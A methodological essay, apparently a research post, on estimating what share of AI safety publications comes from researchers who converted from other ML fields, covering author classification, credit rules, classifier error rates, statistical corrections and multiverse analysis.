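The growth in language-model research doesn't seem to explain all the growth in safety papers. Khanbayov and Kurban's count of language-model papers rose about fourfold between 2023 and 2025, while Silva's count of safety papers rose eightfold. If a constant share of language-model papers had been about safety, both counts should have grown at about the same rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different conferences, but it suggests that researchers either did more safety work on language models or became more willing to present their work as safety.

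### Tests that could separate movement from relabelling

One test is to remove safety terms from an author's papers and measure again how far the author's work has changed. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US grant proposals, used a similar check. It estimated how much language models had been used to write the proposals, but the growing use of AI in science could have distorted the estimate by adding AI terms to them. The study removed those terms at every stage and repeated the estimate. The new results correlated highly with the old ones in all four datasets.

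To study moves into AI safety, researchers could calculate the distance between each author's earlier and later abstracts twice, once with words such as "safe", "aligned" and "trustworthy" and once without them. If hiding the words removed most of the distance, the author probably changed little besides those words. Researchers should report the distances as well as the correlation between the two sets, which would be perfect even if hiding the words halved every distance. They would also need to choose the words carefully, because hiding "jailbreak", which names the thing under study rather than an aim as "trustworthy" often does, could conceal a real change of subject.

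A related test would measure how much the classifier depends on wording. Researchers could take abstracts from 2018, have a language model rewrite them in current safety vocabulary without changing the experiments described, and classify both versions. If the classifier labeled many abstracts as safety research only after rewording, changes in vocabulary alone could account for a considerable part of the field's growth.

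The most direct test is to compare the experiments. Readers who can't see the titles or dates could record which model each paper studied, what the researchers did to it and how they measured success. By this test, the attack researcher's work changed a great deal, while the NLP researcher who still trains probes may have changed only the model. Silva's data include the methods and types of evidence in each paper, but only for papers that passed the first screen for safety or ethics. A study of careers would need the same information for authors' earlier papers, and would often have to get it from the full text.

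Recent changes in official names offer one more test of whether researchers choose their words to suit governments and funders. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify the safety of AI systems, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and the United States replaced its own AI Safety Institute later that year. If researchers do choose their words this way, some should now write "security" where they once wrote "safety" while running similar experiments, and a keyword search would count them as having left the field.

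## Converts and researchers trained inside the field

Many authors of safety papers started in safety rather than switching to it. A study must therefore sort all authors by what they did before to measure how much of the work comes from converts. Four classes are enough if one is for people whose past cannot be determined from the records.

| Class | Meaning | Working rule |
|---|---|---|
| Convert | An established ML researcher who took up safety | At least three papers before the first safety paper, half or more of them on ML |
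| Field-trained researcher | Someone who learned to do research by working on safety | At most two papers before the first safety paper |
| Arrival from outside ML | An established researcher from another discipline | At least three papers before the first safety paper, fewer than half of them on ML |
| Unresolved author | Someone who could belong to any of the other classes | Uncertain identity or missing early papers |

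The threshold of three papers is a choice, and a lower one would count more authors as converts. An author's class depends only on what they published before their first safety paper, so someone who left computer vision for safety in 2017 still counts as a convert in 2026.

Researchers who enter AI safety from outside ML need their own class because there may be quite a few of them. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports a steady flow of researchers into AI from statistical physics, molecular biology and electrical engineering. If safety also attracts such people, counting them as converts would overstate how many of its researchers came from ML.

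### Three hard cases

Moreau, an invented doctoral student, publishes two vision papers in the first year and switches to interpretability in the second. Under the working rule, Moreau counts as field-trained, which seems right because most of the training was in safety. But a classmate who published three quick vision papers before making the same switch would count as a convert.

A rule based on dates avoids this problem. It could treat anyone who publishes on safety within two years of starting a doctorate as field-trained, however many papers came first. The start dates are hard to find, though. Jurgens found them for 1,228 doctoral students in NLP, 1,010 from OpenReview profiles and 150 from ORCID records. For the other 68, Jurgens subtracted five years from the dissertation date. European doctorates often take only about three years, so subtracting five could make a student who worked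 on safety from the beginning appear to have switched in the third year.

How Moreau is classified also depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher studying whether safety is drawing students away from computer vision would count Moreau as a loss to vision. A study could report students who switch as a separate group within the field-trained class, so that readers can reclassify them.

Adeyemi, also invented, wrote one NLP paper during a master's degree and then joined a safety fellowship, which pairs participants with experienced mentors. Adeyemi's first safety paper came out of the fellowship. Adeyemi is field-trained under the working rule, but would be a convert if one earlier ML paper were enough. The threshold probably matters more for people like Adeyemi than for professors, who would count as converts under almost any threshold. Publication records also omit experience outside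 research. A fellow who had spent ten years as an engineer at an AI company without publishing would look the same as a new graduate.

The third case, Sato, is field-trained because Sato's first papers were on safety. Sato's supervisor, Brandt, published forty papers on robot learning before converting. Without Brandt's move, Sato might have trained in robotics, so a count of Brandt's own papers understates what the move contributed. Calling Sato a convert would be worse, because Sato has only worked on safety. It is better to keep Sato in the field-trained class and record the supervisor's class separately.

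Supervisors seem to influence their students' choices. Jurgens modelled whether new NLP researchers published most of their first three papers at NLP venues. Among students with known supervisors, the odds of doing so were about four times as high if the supervisor worked entirely on NLP as if the supervisor did none. The result concerns venues, and students may choose supervisors who share their interests, but something similar could easily happen in AI safety.

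### Dividing the credit

Converts' share of safety output is the share of credit that goes to converts, averaged over all safety papers:

C = (1/N) Σ<sub>p</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>ip</sub> c<sub>i</sub>.

Here N is the number of safety papers, w<sub>ip</sub> is author i's share of the credit for paper p, and c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if author i is a convert and 0 otherwise. The shares for each paper add up to 1. Under equal credit, each of a paper's n authors gets 1/n. Under first-author or last-author credit, that author gets all of it.

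Suppose that the three people above write a paper with Brandt and "J. Lee", whose name matches dozens of researchers.

| Position | Author | Class | Equal credit | First-author credit | Last-author credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sato | Field-trained | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | Moreau | Field-trained | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Adeyemi | Field-trained | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | J. Lee | Unresolved | 20% | 0% | 0% |
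| 5 | Brandt | Convert | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| | **Converts' share** | | **20%** | **0%** | **100%** |

Converts get 0%, 20% or 100% of the credit for the same paper, depending on how credit is assigned. If one earlier ML paper were enough to make someone a convert, Moreau and Adeyemi would also count as converts, and the equal-credit figure would rise from 20% to 60%. The other two figures would stay the same.

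In ML the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is often the supervisor or the head of the team. If converts had 30% of the credit under the first-author rule and 70% under the last-author rule, that would suggest that established ML researchers were leading safety groups while students trained in the field did most of the experiments. Splitting credit equally among all authors would make this pattern harder to see. Li and colleagues also count computer science papers by both equal and first-author credit. Adding the last-author rule would be useful for safety papers, because converts are probably more common as last authors than as first authors.

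Author order is an imperfect guide, because some theorists list names alphabetically and some teams share first authorship. Using only first and last authors also discards a lot of data, and it left Jurgens with 54,257 of 90,400 author-paper records.

### From one figure to a range

J. Lee may be a convert or a beginner, so under equal credit, converts' share of the five-author paper is between 20% and 40%. For a whole collection, let C be the share of credit that belongs to known converts and R the share that belongs to unresolved authors. Converts' share is then between C, if none of the unresolved authors are converts, and C + R, if all of them are.

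In an invented set of 1,000 papers, converts have 450 papers' worth of credit, unresolved authors have 150 and everyone else has 400. The converts' share is then between 45%, if none of the unresolved authors are converts, and 60%, if all of them are. Many studies would drop the unresolved authors, which gives 450/850, or 53%. This is a reasonable estimate only if converts are as common among the unresolved authors as among the rest.

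The mix of converts and field-trained researchers may differ between resolved and unresolved authors. Converts may be more likely to have their papers split across several author profiles, which would leave more of them unresolved. But field-trained researchers can also end up unresolved, because it is hard to confirm that someone is a beginner. If a search finds no earlier papers by J. Lee, there may be none, or the search may have missed them.

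The range may be wider for recent papers, because databases take time to index new work. Suppose, for illustration, that unresolved authors have 2% of the credit for papers up to 2024 and 11% for papers from 2025. In a collection like Silva's, where 59% of the confirmed papers are from 2025, about 7% of all the credit would be unresolved. The choice of credit rule can produce much more uncertainty than that.

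### The missing estimate

No published study appears to report converts' share of safety papers under any of these credit rules. Among the closest studies, Silva did not examine authors' careers, and Li and colleagues studied computer science as a whole.

Lu and colleagues use the closest method. Repeating their calculation of yearly inflow for AI safety, with migrants and new entrants reported separately, would give an estimate for authors, though not yet for papers.

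Jurgens studied where new NLP researchers publish, using two definitions of "new". The first covered 3,568 people whose earliest first-author NLP paper appeared between 2019 and 2024. The second covered 1,228 students known to have started a doctorate in those years. Both groups included only people with at least three first-author NLP papers.

The definition of the larger group requires a first NLP paper in the period but allows earlier papers on other subjects. An ML researcher who began leading NLP papers in 2021 after ten years of work on image recognition would count as a new entrant, and so would a student publishing for the first time. A study of safety should avoid this definition, because it would put converts and researchers trained in the field in one group.

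Other studies have counted authors, employers and staff in AI safety. Their figures help show where the work comes from, but none of the studies counts converts.

### Links to safety organisations

The conference tracker posted on LessWrong also measured how many safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Its makers searched for these names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements, then used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement. About 600 of the some 2,300 papers with full text had a verified link.

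The tracker gives yearly figures for 2019 and 2026, and subtracting them from the totals gives approximate figures for the years between.

| Years | Safety papers with full text | Linked to a listed organisation or funder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | about 1,320 | about 445 | about 34% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 954 | 150 | 16% |

The tracker's makers infer that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. The yearly number of papers grew by 945 between 2019 and 2026, and papers with no link made up 800 of that increase. The makers describe the share of linked papers as slightly shrinking, but it was about half as large in 2026 as in 2020–2025. The 2019 share deserves little weight because one paper more or less would have changed it by 11 points.

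This is probably right as a statement about organisations, although the list is incomplete. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. Organisations missing from the list could matter more. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history of the field, records 24 new safety organisations in 2024 alone, many with fewer than six people. It also notes that Open Philanthropy, the funder the tracker found in by far the most acknowledgements (120 papers), changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A list with only the old name would miss some papers from 2026. Still, the 2026 share would return to 34% only if the search had missed about 170 linked papers that year, more than it found.

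The figures say much less about careers, because people of any background can work inside or outside these organisations:

| Invented author | Class | Link to a listed organisation or funder |
|---|---|---|
| Vision professor who starts work on jailbreaks with a government grant | Convert | No |
| That professor's new student, whose first paper is on jailbreaks | Field-trained | No |
| Robotics researcher who joins the safety team at Anthropic | Convert | Yes |
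| Student who writes a first paper during a fellowship | Field-trained | Yes |

The 800 additional papers without a link could come mostly from professors like the first or mostly from students like the second. Papers with a link can also come from converts. If Open Philanthropy pays an established ML professor to start working on safety, the funding links the resulting paper to the safety organisations, even though the professor is a convert.

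Counting a fellowship as a paper's host, as the tracker does even if the fellowship appears only in the acknowledgements, has a similar effect. This is partly why MATS, a large fellowship programme, heads the list of main organisations with 48 papers, ahead of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. A fellow may be a doctoral student with several ML papers who spends a few months at MATS under a mentor from a university. The tracker would assign that fellow's paper to a dedicated organisation, even though the fellow might be a convert who returns to an ordinary ML department.

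The tracker has a stricter rule for companies: a company counts as a paper's main organisation only if its staff led the paper. If having any author from the company were enough, Google DeepMind's total would rise from 42 to 107, overtaking that of MATS.

### A network of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 forum post by two doctoral students in social science, describes a coauthor network that includes some career moves. The students hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015–2025, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

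Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across these papers, but they made up over 60% of the most central quarter of the network. Most of them had changed employers in mid-career, rather than going from graduate school to a first job outside a university.

This finding concerns employers, so it isn't evidence of conversion. Someone who leaves a university for OpenAI may have worked on safety in both places, and some professors convert without changing jobs. The collection also contains only safety papers, so an author's earlier work on computer vision, for example, would not appear in it. The finding rests on only about 180 people, 10% of 1,815.

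Part of the link between centrality and multiple affiliations comes from how many papers an author has. The post measures centrality by how often an author lies on the shortest chain of coauthors between two other people. An author with one paper in the collection always scores zero, because their coauthors are all directly linked to one another. An author also needs at least two papers to show different employers on different papers. People with several papers are therefore more likely both to be central and to have several affiliations, even if changing employer does nothing to connect the field.

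Readers of the post raised three objections. The first was that 200 papers are too few. One reader pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the published lists from MATS and similar programmes would bring the collection to 400–500. The students agreed that a larger and less selective collection would be an important check and said they planned one. They had avoided using keywords because they feared distorting the picture of such a fragmented field.

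Fellowships were another concern because they use mentors from universities and, as the students acknowledged, fellows may list their graduate programme as their affiliation. Universities could therefore look more central than they are, and the tracker could assign a paper to MATS while the network assigns it to a university. The students promised to find out how often fellows do this.

The third objection was that the reading lists reflect one community's view of what is important. The same reader noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which would be a far larger population even after strict filtering. The students replied that any hand-picked sample reflects opinions, which was why they had asked for comments. They had considered using citations but found them harder to interpret than coauthorship.

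This last objection is the most serious for a study of converts. An ML researcher who writes one competent paper on jailbreaks and then returns to other work is unlikely to appear in a collection of landmark papers. Such a collection will therefore leave out many visitors and recent converts, and it can't show how much they contribute to the field's output.

### Counting authors and counting staff

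The much larger Roytburg and Miller dataset of safety and ethics papers from 2020–2025 has the opposite problem, because only 4,564 of its 20,690 authors have two or more papers in it.

| Authors' papers | All authors | Two or more papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
| Ethics only | 7,264 | 1,003 | 14% |
| Mixed | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |

About 8,400 people had a single safety paper. Some are students who published it in 2025 and have not had time to write another. Others may be senior ML researchers whose papers on other topics are not in the set. Without those papers, nobody can tell beginners from visitors or converts.

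An author with one safety paper and one ethics paper counts as mixed, which removes some of the more productive people from the safety group, so the 13% figure is not the share of safety authors who continue. Roytburg and Miller left single-paper authors out of their network because it would have been too sparse to analyse, and they warn that its results may not represent newcomers. Excluding those authors was sensible for a study of collaboration, but a study of converts would need them.

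Estimates of the number of people who work on safety are far lower. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that technical safety research has 604 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the size of each from its website, LinkedIn page and research, ending with what the post calls an intuitive guess.

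Roytburg and Miller's 9,634 safety-only authors are 16 times as many as McAleese's 604 technical staff. Several differences between the two counts help to explain this:

- **Time spent on safety.** An ML professor who contributes to one safety paper in six years counts as a full author. In full-time equivalents, the same work might come to a few weeks.
- **Period.** The author count includes everyone who published between 2020 and 2025, even those who have left research. The headcount describes one year.
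- **Definition.** Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability for ordinary models. McAleese looked for teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.
- **Place of work.** Groups at universities make up only about 130 of the 604, and only one group on the technical list is in China. ML conferences publish a great deal of work from universities, and much of it from China.

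The first difference may be the most important. If we count only safety authors with at least two papers, 1,233 remain, about twice the headcount. The two counts are this close partly by luck, since the headcount includes staff who rarely publish and the author count excludes people with mixed records. But the result suggests that the gap is largely people who have written one safety paper and spend most of their time on something else.

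The headcount is probably too low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 in the table. Another noticed that McAleese had raised the estimates for past years since an earlier version, apparently after finding people who were already in the field in those years. This reader argued that if the pattern continued, the true figure would be 50–100% higher. The top of that range, 1,208 people, would still be only an eighth of the number of authors.

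McAleese replied that the new version covered more organisations and used a simpler model, which gives each organisation its present size in every year since it was founded. In the model, Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, long before that was plausible. This inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower, so McAleese's estimate of 21% growth a year is probably too low.

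It is safer to compare the two estimates that McAleese made at the time, about 300 technical staff in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. While this number doubled, the tracker's count of safety papers at three conferences rose about 15-fold, from 48 to 744. Unless staff at safety organisations became many times more productive, or submitted far more of their work to conferences, most of the additional papers must have come from outside these organisations. This supports the tracker's inference about organisations but leaves the same uncertainty about careers, because the papers could have come from converts, students at ordinary universities or researchers whose existing work now counts as safety.

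The difference between authors and staff would also affect an estimate of converts. Suppose that 500 field-trained researchers work on safety full-time and 1,000 converts spend a fifth of their time on it. Converts are then two thirds of the people but do only 200 of the 700 full-time equivalents of work, or 29%. Their share of papers could fall between these figures or outside them, depending on how many papers they contribute to and which credit rule applies.

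### Who trained the students

Crediting converts with the students they train requires data on who supervised whom. Jurgens found a usable supervisor's record for only 374 of the 1,228 doctoral students, because the only source was an optional entry in OpenReview profiles. If 60% of the known supervisors of safety students were converts, the share for all students could range from about 18% to 88%.

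Dissertation records are much more complete. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) used ProQuest, a dissertation database, to identify the supervisors of 96.6% of the faculty members in its sample. However, the sample contained only professors, and many safety researchers work at companies and non-profits.

*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) used ProQuest's records of US doctorates and matched supervisors' names and universities to lists of faculty, which produced 355,583 pairs of supervisors and students. The study included only people who graduated before 2020, so that they had time to build a publication record.

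Most students who trained in safety are too recent for that approach. Many who published their first safety paper in 2025 have yet to submit a dissertation, so ProQuest has no record of them. A study could instead treat the most frequent last author on a student's early papers as the likely supervisor, and check this guess against the OpenReview profiles that name a supervisor. The guess would often be wrong for fellows such as Adeyemi, because a fellow's mentor may be the last author on a single paper and have no further part in their training.

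## How classification choices change the estimate

Sorting authors by what they published before their first safety paper requires correct labels for their whole publication lists. One wrong label can put an author in the wrong class, so a classifier that labels most papers correctly can still misclassify many authors.

### From wrong papers to wrong people

Let f be the false positive rate, the share of ordinary papers that a classifier labels as safety. It gets one ordinary paper right with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it gets all n of an author's ordinary papers right with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one false safety paper is therefore

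1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If a classifier mislabels a fraction f = 1% of non-safety papers as safety papers, an author with n = 20 papers, none of them on safety, has an 18.2% chance of at least one false positive. This is the risk already noted for the first-paper rule. Requiring two safety papers reduces it to 1.7%, because the chance of exactly one false positive is nf(1 − f)<sup>n−1</sup>, or 16.5%.

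| Ordinary papers | f = 1%, one paper enough | f = 1%, two papers needed | f = 4%, one paper enough | f = 4%, two papers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% | 55.8% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 87.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% | 98.3% | 91.3% |

Classification errors are most likely to affect prolific authors, because each paper is another chance for a mistake. To get stable measurements, some studies include only people with at least ten or fifty papers, and so they select the people most exposed to these errors.

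In Roytburg and Miller's data, one stray ethics keyword changes an author's label from safety to mixed. The share of mixed authors is 9% among those with one paper and 51% among those with two or more. Stray keywords may explain part of this difference, but many of the mixed authors with two or more papers do work on both subjects.

A false-positive rate (f) of 4% is realistic for some classifiers. In Jurgens's study, a language model labeled 9,705 of 57,173 papers at general ML venues as NLP. About 21% of those labels were wrong, so the model mislabeled roughly 2,000 papers, or 4% of those that were not about NLP. The rate for safety is probably lower, at least in early years. Silva confirmed 34 safety papers among 6,946 in 2020, so f would be 0.5% that year even if all 34 were mistakes. At that rate, an author with 20 ordinary papers would have a 9.5% chance of having at least one wrongly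 labeled as safety. For 2025, when 6.4% of papers carried the safety label, the same reasoning shows only that f was at most 6.4%.

These errors distort the estimate most when real switchers are rare. Suppose that 10,000 established ML authors have 20 ordinary papers each, and that 200 of them later moved into safety. If f is 1% and one paper classified as safety is enough to count as a switch, the other 9,800 authors produce about 1,780 false switchers, and only one in ten apparent switchers is real. Requiring two such papers reduces the false switchers to about 165, and 55% of apparent switchers are then real, assuming all 200 real switchers have written two safety papers.

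False positives tend to raise the share of converts, because most false switchers have published enough before the mislabeled paper to count as converts. A false label very early in a career can lower the share instead. The working rule requires a convert to have at least three earlier papers, so a mistake on any of the first three makes a real convert look field-trained. At f = 1%, this happens to about 3% of converts.

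### Errors that cluster

The formula assumes that classification errors on an author's papers are independent, which is rarely true because people write many papers on the same subject. Silva's first screen wrongly kept some papers on the security of narrow models, and a researcher who has written one of these has usually written several. Jurgens's false positives were largely papers on general ML methods tested on language models, such as ways to make the models run faster.

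*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested automated labelling by giving each language model 64 versions of a prompt and measuring how much the resulting labels disagreed. For several models, disagreement was greatest on texts that people also found hard to code, though the strength and even the direction of this relationship varied between models. Borderline papers seem to be mislabelled more often than others, and some authors write mostly borderline papers.

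If errors cluster in a few authors, the result changes even when the average f stays at 1%. Suppose each author has 20 ordinary papers, and nine authors in ten have no risk of error, while the tenth, who works near the boundary of safety, has an error rate of 10%.

| | Authors with at least one false paper | Authors with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| Errors concentrated in a tenth of authors | 8.8% | 6.1% |

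There are fewer false switchers overall, but the two-paper rule removes far fewer of them, and 61% of the boundary authors pass even this stricter test. They work in robustness, reliability or language-model engineering. Researchers would most expect people in these fields to move into safety, so the false moves look plausible.

### Missed papers

A classifier also misses real safety papers. If it finds 80% of them, about the rate that ETO reports for its own classifier, it misses 20% of converts with one safety paper and 4% of those with two. The two-paper rule, which removes most false switchers, makes this worse. A convert with exactly two safety papers passes only if the classifier finds both, which happens 64% of the time, so the rule excludes the other 36%. When the classifier misses only a convert's first safety paper, the switch still appears, but is dated too late.

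Missing a safety paper can also make a researcher look like a convert. Ito, a hypothetical author, published a paper on badly specified goals in 2017, then four papers on robotics, and returned to safety in 2024. Ito is field-trained, but if the classifier misses the 2017 paper, Ito appears to be a roboticist who converted in 2024. Older safety papers use older vocabulary, so classifiers built around current safety research may miss more than 20% of them. Missed early papers and later papers wrongly classified as safety both inflate the count of converts.

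### Six authors under two definitions

Even if every paper were labeled correctly, the estimate would still depend on how safety is defined. The six invented authors below have published three kinds of papers: papers on reliability, which count as safety only under the broad definition; papers that count under both definitions; and papers on other ML topics. The same three-paper rule separates converts from field-trained researchers.

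| Author | Other ML | Reliability | Safety under both definitions | Class, narrow definition | Class, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abara | 2015, 2017, 2019 | – | 2023, 2024 | Convert | Convert |
| Bianchi | – | 2016, 2018, 2020, 2021 | 2023, 2024 | Convert | Field-trained |
| Castillo | 2014, 2015, 2017, 2018 | 2021, 2023 | – | Not a safety author | Convert |
| Dahl | – | – | 2021, 2022, 2024 | Field-trained | Field-trained |
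| Eze | 2016, 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022 | – | 2024 | Convert | Convert |
| Fischer | 2017 | 2019, 2021 | 2024 | Convert | Field-trained |

Requiring two safety papers removes Eze under both definitions. It removes Fischer only under the narrow one, because the broad definition gives Fischer three safety papers. The share of converts among safety authors is then:

| Definition | At least one safety paper | At least two safety papers |
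|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Broad | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The same set of careers yields four estimates between 40% and 80%, depending on the classification choices. Widening the definition of safety adds Castillo, who moved from other ML topics into reliability. It also reclassifies Bianchi and Fischer as field-trained, because their first safety papers now date from 2016 and 2019, before they had published much.

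In this example the second effect is larger, and the share falls. It could as easily rise. If Bianchi and Fischer had careers like Castillo's, the one-paper share would go from 2 of 3 under the narrow definition to 5 of 6 under the broad one. In general, let c be the number of converts among N safety authors under the narrow definition. Widening it adds a new converts and b new field-trained researchers, and gives d of the old converts such an early starting date that they become field-trained. The new share is

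(c + a − d) / (N + a + b).

Nobody has published values of a, b and d for AI safety, so nobody can predict the direction of the change. Silva labels reliability papers differently from Roytburg and Miller, which suggests that a and d could both be large. A study could measure a and d using Silva's separate label for reliability if it also labelled the authors' papers from before 2020.

### Checking the labels

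A study should use the same definition, prompt and model for every year. If a newer model labels the recent papers, a difference between the models can look like a change in researchers' careers. Keeping the same model is easier if it can be downloaded. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated three published social science studies with different methods, and left out two commercially hosted language models because their results cannot be reproduced reliably.

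The next step is to test the classifier on papers from every period, because a random sample can easily miss the early years of a fast-growing field. For the second stage of labelling, Silva checked about 100 randomly chosen papers from the safety class, as well as those on race. A sample of that size would include, on average, only one of the 34 safety papers confirmed for 2020. A study of converts should draw equal samples from early and recent years, and include ordinary papers by people who later became safety authors. It should also check papers without abstracts separately. About 9% of the papers by Jurgens's established authors had no abstract, so the model classified them by title alone.

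People should then read the papers behind each apparent switch. Of the 10,000 authors above, about 2,000 appear to have switched, most with a single flagged paper, so a small team could check them in a few weeks. The team should also check a random sample of the other authors, because reading only flagged papers cannot reveal the ones that were missed. It would also help to run several prompts on every paper and have a person read those with conflicting labels, though the prompts can all give the same wrong label.

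Human labels seem to be worth the expense. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were further to the right than another's. The labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the most capable models they tested and half the time with small ones. Today's stronger models should do better, but the study found that even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions. When the researchers used only 100 human labels, the rate of false discoveries stayed near 10%, compared with 30–40% when they combined human and machine labels without correction. However, such a small sample misses many real effects.

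### Correcting for known errors

If a study knows its error rates, it can correct a measured share. Let θ be the true share of safety papers, r the share of them that the classifier finds, and p the share of all papers that it labels as safety. The labelled papers are the safety papers it found plus the ordinary papers it got wrong, so p = θr + (1 − θ)f. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

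This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for labels from language models and provides confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in r and f.

Correcting for classification errors can change the trend as well as the level. Silva's first screen labelled about 2% of papers as safety in 2020 and 8% in 2025, a fourfold rise. If, for illustration, the screen caught 80% of safety papers (r) and mislabelled 1% of other papers as safety (f) in both years, the corrected shares are 1.3% and 8.9%, a sevenfold rise.

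*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the result depends heavily on f for rare topics. If f were 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected share for 2020 would fall by half, to 0.6%. Small tests can't measure f this precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked its classifier on 94 negative cases, found three errors, and then used the correction. Its measured false positive rate was therefore 3.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. A study would need to check about 1,500 ordinary papers to measure a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point.

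The formula also assumes that r and f are the same for all the papers it corrects. A rate measured on papers from 2025 may not apply to papers from 2018, so a study of AI safety should estimate r and f separately by period and subject. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, since r − f is then close to zero.

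Correcting the number of papers does not identify which authors the classifier got wrong. The same formula can be applied to authors, but a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can change the result a lot. In the example of 10,000 authors, 19.8% appear to have switched, and 18.2% of non-switchers are wrongly counted as switchers, which gives the right answer of 2%. If the study estimated the false-positive rate at 19% instead, the answer would be 1%. This is a strong reason to check apparent switchers by hand and use the formula for the remaining errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) offers a more flexible method, which uses a hand-labelled sample to model how the errors relate to other variables in the analysis, such as an author's age or number of papers.

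### Reporting every reasonable combination

Several defensible versions of the analysis will remain after these checks. Linde and colleagues recommend running all of them, a method called multiverse analysis. Researchers list their decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense and repeat the analysis with each remaining combination.

Repeating a study in many versions can separate solid results from weak ones. Linde and colleagues repeated a study that had found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. They planned 144 versions, and the estimate had the same direction in every version that ran. Another study had found that schoolchildren tend to spend time with classmates who are about as helpful as they are. Only 47 of 324 versions clearly supported this, and the choice of similarity measure affected the result most.

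Two definitions of AI safety, two thresholds for safety papers, three credit rules, two sources of author identities and two look-back periods would give 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions of the estimate, which should not all be averaged together. Linde and colleagues adopt a distinction between alternatives that are about equally good ways to answer the same question and alternatives that change the question. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are two ways to find the same person's papers, so their results belong together. The narrow and broad definitions cover different fields, and first-author and last-author credit measure different contributions. Results for each definition and type of credit should appear side by side, each with the range produced by the equivalent choices.

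The topics used to classify an author's earlier work also need testing, and a finer set is not always better. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), a study of high-energy physicists, compared its main set of topics with a coarser and a finer one. The coarser set put many kinds of experiment under one topic and hid real changes in the field, but the finer set was worse than the main one at separating black hole research from cosmology.

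Running more versions of an analysis is not always better. Linde and colleagues discuss a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations. A critic argued that its bad models obscured the valid ones. A researcher could also run a thousand nearly identical versions and present their agreement as proof. Choosing the versions in advance and letting other experts object to them protects against both problems, and against bias in the choice itself. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 analyses of one survey question about immigration and welfare. Agents assigned opposing views did not choose their methods at random, even though the analyses contained no major methodological errors.

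### Which conclusions could survive

When a study publishes only one of 48 possible percentages, a sceptic can fairly call it worthless, since anyone can pick the answer they like. If the versions ran from 40% to 80%, as they do for the six invented authors, a headline of "67% of safety researchers are converts" would mostly reflect the choices behind it. The study could not establish whether converts were a majority.

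Even a range of 40% to 80% in a large sample would contradict both the view that safety research comes almost entirely from people trained in the field and the view that it comes almost entirely from converts. Some patterns may also hold under every definition and threshold, even when the estimated share of converts varies. In the six-author example, requiring a second safety paper lowers the share of converts under both definitions. In real data, converts might consistently have a larger share of the last-author credit than of the first-author credit.

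The comparison with another fast-growing ML topic also has a good chance of holding under different classification choices. Suppose the share of converts ranges from 40% to 80% for safety and from 25% to 60% for the other topic, depending on those choices. The ranges overlap, but if safety's share is at least ten points higher whenever both topics are classified the same way, the finding that safety has a higher share doesn't depend on the choices. The comparison requires equally careful definitions of both topics and separate error rates for each. A topic with clear boundaries, such as a particular type of model, would produce fewer false switchers than safety, and this could account for the whole difference.

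Linde and colleagues stress that agreement between versions is not proof. If all 48 versions use only conference papers, all of them will wrongly count some forum writers as converts. Small differences are especially doubtful. Baumann and colleagues found error rates approaching 70% for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, and the risk fell as effects grew. The labels could easily produce a two-point gap between safety and another topic, but a thirty-point gap would be much harder to explain that way.
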